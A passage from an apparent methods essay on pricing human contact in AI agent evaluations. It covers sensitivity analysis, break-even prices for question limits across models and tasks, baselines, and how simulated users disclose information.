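The $50 failure cost in the opening table is as much of an assumption as the price. With all contacts charged at $2 and no delay cost, the gated configuration's lead is

0.18 × (50 + failure cost) − 16

This is zero when a failure costs about $39, or about $83 if each contact causes $1 of delay. Readers can probably judge whether a failed task in their own work does $39 of damage, even if they have never thought about the price of an interruption.

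The formula assumes that failures are equally harmful in both configurations. An approval may stop the worst actions without making the task succeed, so the gated configuration's failures could be milder. If a failure costs $50 with approvals and $80 without them, the gated configuration's lead rises from $2 to $14. Recording only success and failure would miss this difference, so an experiment should also record what the agent did in each failed run, such as stopping without acting or sending money to the wrong account.

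### Drawing every input at once

The last analysis varies all the uncertain numbers together. *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* (Wolff, Qendri and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure in health economics, probabilistic sensitivity analysis. The analyst chooses a distribution for each uncertain input in advance, draws a random value from each, recalculates the outcome, and repeats. Many journals and funding agencies require it. *Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis* (Briggs, Weinstein and Fenwick, 2012), a good-practice report for medical decision models, justifies this kind of analysis on the grounds that the value of such a model lies partly in "the systematic examination and responsible reporting of uncertainty".

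A version small enough for a spreadsheet gives each of four inputs three equally likely values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in success from human contact | 9 points | 18 points | 27 points |
| Price per contact | $0.50 | $1 | $2 |
| Delay cost per contact | $0 | $0.50 | $1 |
| Cost of a failure | $0 | $50 | $100 |

The gated configuration wins in 51 of the 81 combinations (63%), with an average lead of $4.67 over all 81. The gain in success and the failure cost matter equally, and more than the other two inputs. Raising either from its low value to its high value increases the average lead by $18 and the gated configuration's wins from 9 of 27 combinations to 23. Raising the price per contact from $0.50 to $2 lowers the average lead by $12 and the wins from 23 to 10. Running more tasks would narrow the range for the gain in success, but the failure cost and the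 price have to be measured separately. An experimenter with time to measure only one of them should probably choose the failure cost.

A full analysis would use thousands of draws and take the gain in success from the bootstrap samples. The small version gives the extreme gains the same weight as the middle one, which exaggerates the uncertainty in the gain. The full analysis should also draw the price and the delay cost jointly if busy people are likely to have high values for both.

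The share of wins alone can mislead. A configuration that wins by $1 in 70% of draws and loses by $10 in the rest is $2.30 worse on average. Wolff and colleagues recommend also reporting the expected loss, which is how far an option falls short of the best option in each draw, averaged over all draws. In the example comparing the gated and autonomous configurations, the expected loss per task is $2.77 for always choosing the gated one and $7.43 for always choosing the autonomous one. The $2.77 is also the value of information to the experimenter, rather than to the agent, because it is the most it would be worth paying per task to learn the true inputs before choosing.

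Expected loss is especially useful when an experiment has many gated designs. If ten designs differ only in their question limits, they split the wins, so each one looks like a poor choice. In a comparison of 37 breast-cancer screening strategies, Wolff and colleagues found one that had the highest expected net benefit over a range of prices but less than a 20% chance of being the best.

Some choices should not be varied in the draws. *Critical assessment of uncertainty in economic evaluations on influenza vaccines* distinguishes uncertain data, such as efficacy and unit costs, from choices of method, such as whose costs to include, and recommends separate scenarios for departures from standard methods. Whether to charge for approvals is a choice of method. If the example charges only for questions, the gated configuration wins 73 of the 81 combinations and ties in four. Reporting 63% with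 approvals charged and 90% without is much clearer than combining them into a single percentage that describes neither rule.

An experimenter may have no good evidence for any distribution. *Probability bound analysis* deals with this problem in medical models whose evidence for an input is incomplete or missing. The simplest response is to report the extremes. Here the gated configuration could trail by as much as $19.50 or lead by as much as $36.50, which at least shows how much depends on the missing evidence.

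### The price in a customer-service experiment

Zhang and colleagues published enough data to apply several of these tests. They chose their illustrative price of 0.03 per cost unit after the evaluation. The table shows average net utility for eight models, on a scale of 0 to 100, recalculated from the paper's published rewards and costs.

| Price per unit | No limit | Limit of three | Limit of two | Limit of one | No optional questions |
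|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | **45.0** | 43.8 | 43.3 | 41.1 | 35.4 |
| 0.02 | 40.6 | 40.9 | **41.1** | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 0.03 | 36.1 | 38.1 | **39.0** | 38.7 | 35.4 |
| 0.05 | 27.3 | 32.4 | 34.8 | **36.3** | 35.4 |
| 0.10 | 5.2 | 18.2 | 24.1 | 30.4 | **35.4** |

Four of the five settings rank first at some price. Every limit beats unlimited asking at 0.03 and loses to it at 0.01. A limit of three and unlimited asking score the same at 0.018, with an interval from 0.012 to 0.024. The illustrative price of 0.03 is above that whole interval, so random variation between tasks doesn't explain the limit's advantage there. But the advantage depends on accepting a price above about 0.02, and the experiment doesn't show that real customers would.

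Choosing the price afterwards doesn't make the result wrong, and Zhang and colleagues publish the break-even prices so that readers can apply a price of their own. But choosing it in advance would have removed any doubt about whether the results influenced it. Their list of the best setting at each price also omits the version with no optional questions. At a price of 0.10, the best setting listed is a limit of one question, although asking no optional questions scores five points more on average. GPT-6-Astra is an exception, because its single question is worth asking up to a price of about 0.12.

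The comparison between the question-checking agent and the ordinary agent under the same limits is even more sensitive to the price. The two break even at a price of 0.032, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.053, so they are tied at the illustrative price. A modest change in the price in either direction would favor one of them.

### A price that splits the models

The averages also combine models that use answers very differently. Zhang and colleagues report how many points of reward each model gains per cost unit, compared with asking no optional questions. Dividing that figure by 100 gives the model's break-even price. For a model that gains 7.8 points per unit, asking raises net reward as long as a unit costs less than 0.078.

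| Model | Reward gained by unlimited asking | Cost units per session | Break-even price, no limit | Break-even price, limit of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 23.0 | 2.95 | 0.078 | 0.089 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29.7 | 4.08 | 0.073 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.6 | 4.49 | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8 | 4.29 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.1 | 1.82 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14.5 | 7.75 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
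| GPT-4.1 | 10.9 | 6.72 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.5 | 3.31 | 0.008 | 0.019 |

At a price of 0.05, unlimited asking is worthwhile only for GPT-6-Astra and Grok 4.6, so two research teams running the same experiment with different models could reach opposite conclusions about whether agents should ask questions. At 0.01 they would nearly always agree, because asking is worthwhile for every model except Llama 4 Maverick, whose gain is not clearly above zero anyway.

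The result also depends on how a study averages over models. Dividing the average gain by the average cost gives an increase of 0.8 points of reward per unit for a limit of three, while calculating the change for each model first and then averaging gives 0.47. The first method gives more weight to models that ask a lot. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 ask a lot for little benefit, so cutting their questions improves the overall ratio more than the typical model's ratio.

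Differences between tasks are just as large. Unlimited asking breaks even with asking nothing at a price of 0.018 on airline and telecom tasks, 0.037 on retail tasks and 0.090 on shopping tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested five of the models on research questions, where the simulated human held clues to the answer. There, limits of one to eight questions lowered reward by 3.1 points on average and saved about 0.45 units, so the break-even price was about 0.07. A price of 0.05 therefore favors limits in customer service and unlimited asking in research.

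### Rescoring old runs or running the agents again

All of these recalculations apply new prices to finished conversations. They are exact and take little compute, and they are the right method if the agent wouldn't know the price in real use. If the agent would know the price, it might ask less when questions are expensive, and measuring that change requires a new run.

Rescoring old runs at a new price can produce a different winner from rerunning the agent with that price. In the dollar example with failure costs, suppose a contact costs $2.40. Rescoring the old runs puts the gated configuration $1.20 behind. But an agent told about the higher price might drop its two least useful questions and lose three percentage points of success. The gain from human contact would fall from $18 to $15 and the cost from $19.20 to $14.40, which would put the gated configuration $0.60 ahead. An agent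 that responds well to a price should do at least as well as its rescored result, because it can always keep its old behavior.

Many agents don't respond well to changes in price, as the robot experiment by Pathak and Krishna showed. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in question answering and then fixed it through training. Their assistant's instructions state a cost for each clarifying question and for each word of the final answer. When asked an ambiguous question, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, the assistant can guess whether the user means the men's or the women's team, answer for both, or ask.

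Without training, the tested models failed to adjust to the stated costs, even when told to reason about which move would earn the most. The researchers then had Gemma 2 9B hold many practice conversations with a simulated user under different costs. For each question and pair of costs, they found the sequence of moves that earned the most on average over all the meanings the user might have had, so that a lucky guess wouldn't count as a good strategy. They trained the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. After a few rounds, it adjusted to the costs in its instructions, including costs it hadn't seen in training.

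If an agent ignores stated prices, rerunning it should give about the same result as rescoring, apart from random variation. If an agent is trained to respond to prices, or subtracts the price in program code as Dong and colleagues' does, rescoring can seriously understate how well it would do at a different price. A reasonable compromise is to rescore at every price in the range and rerun at two or three prices near the break-even point, where a change in behavior is most likely to change the winner.

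### Forbidding questions is a weak baseline

The gain from human contact also depends on how good the autonomous configuration is. The easiest way to build one is to take an agent designed to ask questions and prevent it from asking them. Zhang and colleagues made their no-question version this way, without tuning it.

An agent built to ask questions may keep trying to ask after it reaches its limit. In the support tasks, an agent that does this eventually sends the customer a fixed message saying that it can't make further progress. For three GPT models, the rate of these messages was 2.6% with a limit of three questions and 6.2% with a limit of one. Some of the apparent harm from having no answers may therefore come from agents that give up when they could have made a sensible guess.

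In the dollar example, raising the autonomous success rate from 60% to 65% turns the gated configuration's $2 lead into a $3 deficit and lowers the break-even price from $2.25 to about $1.63. In Zhang and colleagues' results, if the version with no optional questions scored five points more, the break-even price of unlimited asking would fall to about 0.061 for both GPT-6-Astra and Grok 4.6, and to 0.021 or less for the other six models. At a price of 0.05, unlimited asking would therefore still come out ahead for those two models and behind for the other six. GPT-6-Astra's break-even price would fall below 0.05 only if the improvement exceeded eight points, and Grok 4.6's only if it exceeded nine.

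Berant and colleagues include two baselines that are harder to beat. One is a model trained on its own best direct answers. It learns the right answer format without learning to ask questions, so comparing against it separates the benefit of asking from the benefit of better formatting. The other always covers several interpretations in one answer, so the user doesn't have to reply but has more to read.

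An agent that acts without asking can still search existing records, choose an action that is easy to undo, or prepare two drafts. For a fair comparison, developers should give the autonomous configuration the same tools as the gated one, tell it that nobody will reply, and put as much effort into tuning it. It could also use some of the money saved on human contact for extra attempts or for checking its work. Dong and colleagues' no-question baseline acts at once and does none of this.

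### How much the simulated human volunteers

A simulated human can answer only what the agent asks or add other useful details. In their smaller test on 60 support tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran each task twice with a reserved customer, who gives details only when asked, and twice with the benchmarks' original instructions. The original instructions also tell the customer to reveal details gradually, but GPT-6-Astra had less to ask under them, and its unrestricted question cost was 47% lower than with the reserved customer.

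With a limit of one question, checking each question before sending it raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points when the customer was instructed to give details only on request, but lowered it by 2.5 points with the original instructions. Each condition had 120 sessions, so these differences amount to about 14 sessions and three sessions, and the loss is much less certain than the gain. For GPT-4.1, checking questions raised reward under both sets of instructions, by 8.3 and 7.5 points.

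The two GPT-6-Astra results rank the methods differently at any reasonable price. With the reserved customer, the checking method earned more reward at a lower cost, so it wins at every price. With the original customer, it lost 2.5 points and saved only 0.03 cost units, so a unit would have to cost about 0.86 of a whole task to make up for the loss. A price sweep with only one kind of customer would have made either ranking look robust.

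The break-even price between unlimited asking and a limit of one question also depends on the customer's instructions. For GPT-6-Astra, it is about 0.106 with the reserved customer and 0.038 with the original instructions. At a price of 0.05, unlimited asking therefore ranks above the limit with the reserved customer but below it with the original instructions.

The comparison also depends on where the simulated human gives extra information. More detail in the opening request helps the autonomous configuration. In the dollar example, raising the autonomous configuration's success rate to 70%, with everything else unchanged, would turn the gated configuration's $2 lead into an $8 deficit. If the simulated human instead gives three answers to one question, the gated configuration needs only six contacts and its lead grows to $6.

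Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody knows which set of instructions is more realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks. The simulators tended to give complete information early, while people gave it in smaller pieces. Agents also succeeded more often with simulators than with people. These results suggest that the reserved customer may be more realistic, but the study didn't test Zhang and colleagues' instructions.

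The simulators in the study's main comparison also differed from one another, scoring from 19.5 to 88.9 on a 100-point measure of how closely their information-sharing matched people's. Separate groups of people scored 97.9. An experimenter should therefore test at least two levels of disclosure and, if possible, check the ranking with a small group of real users.

### What a study should publish

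For other people to recompute a ranking with their own charges, they need:

- the reward for every run of every task in each configuration, with a description of what went wrong in failed runs
- the number of messages, individual questions, approvals, corrections and required requests in each run, preferably with the transcripts
- the length of each wait and whether the agent could work during it
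- every price, delay cost, failure cost and task value used, with the reason for it, when the researchers chose it and whether the agents knew it
- the instructions, tools and tuning of the autonomous configuration
- the model and instructions behind the simulated human, including what it may volunteer
- the break-even price for each pair of configurations, by model and type of task, with an interval
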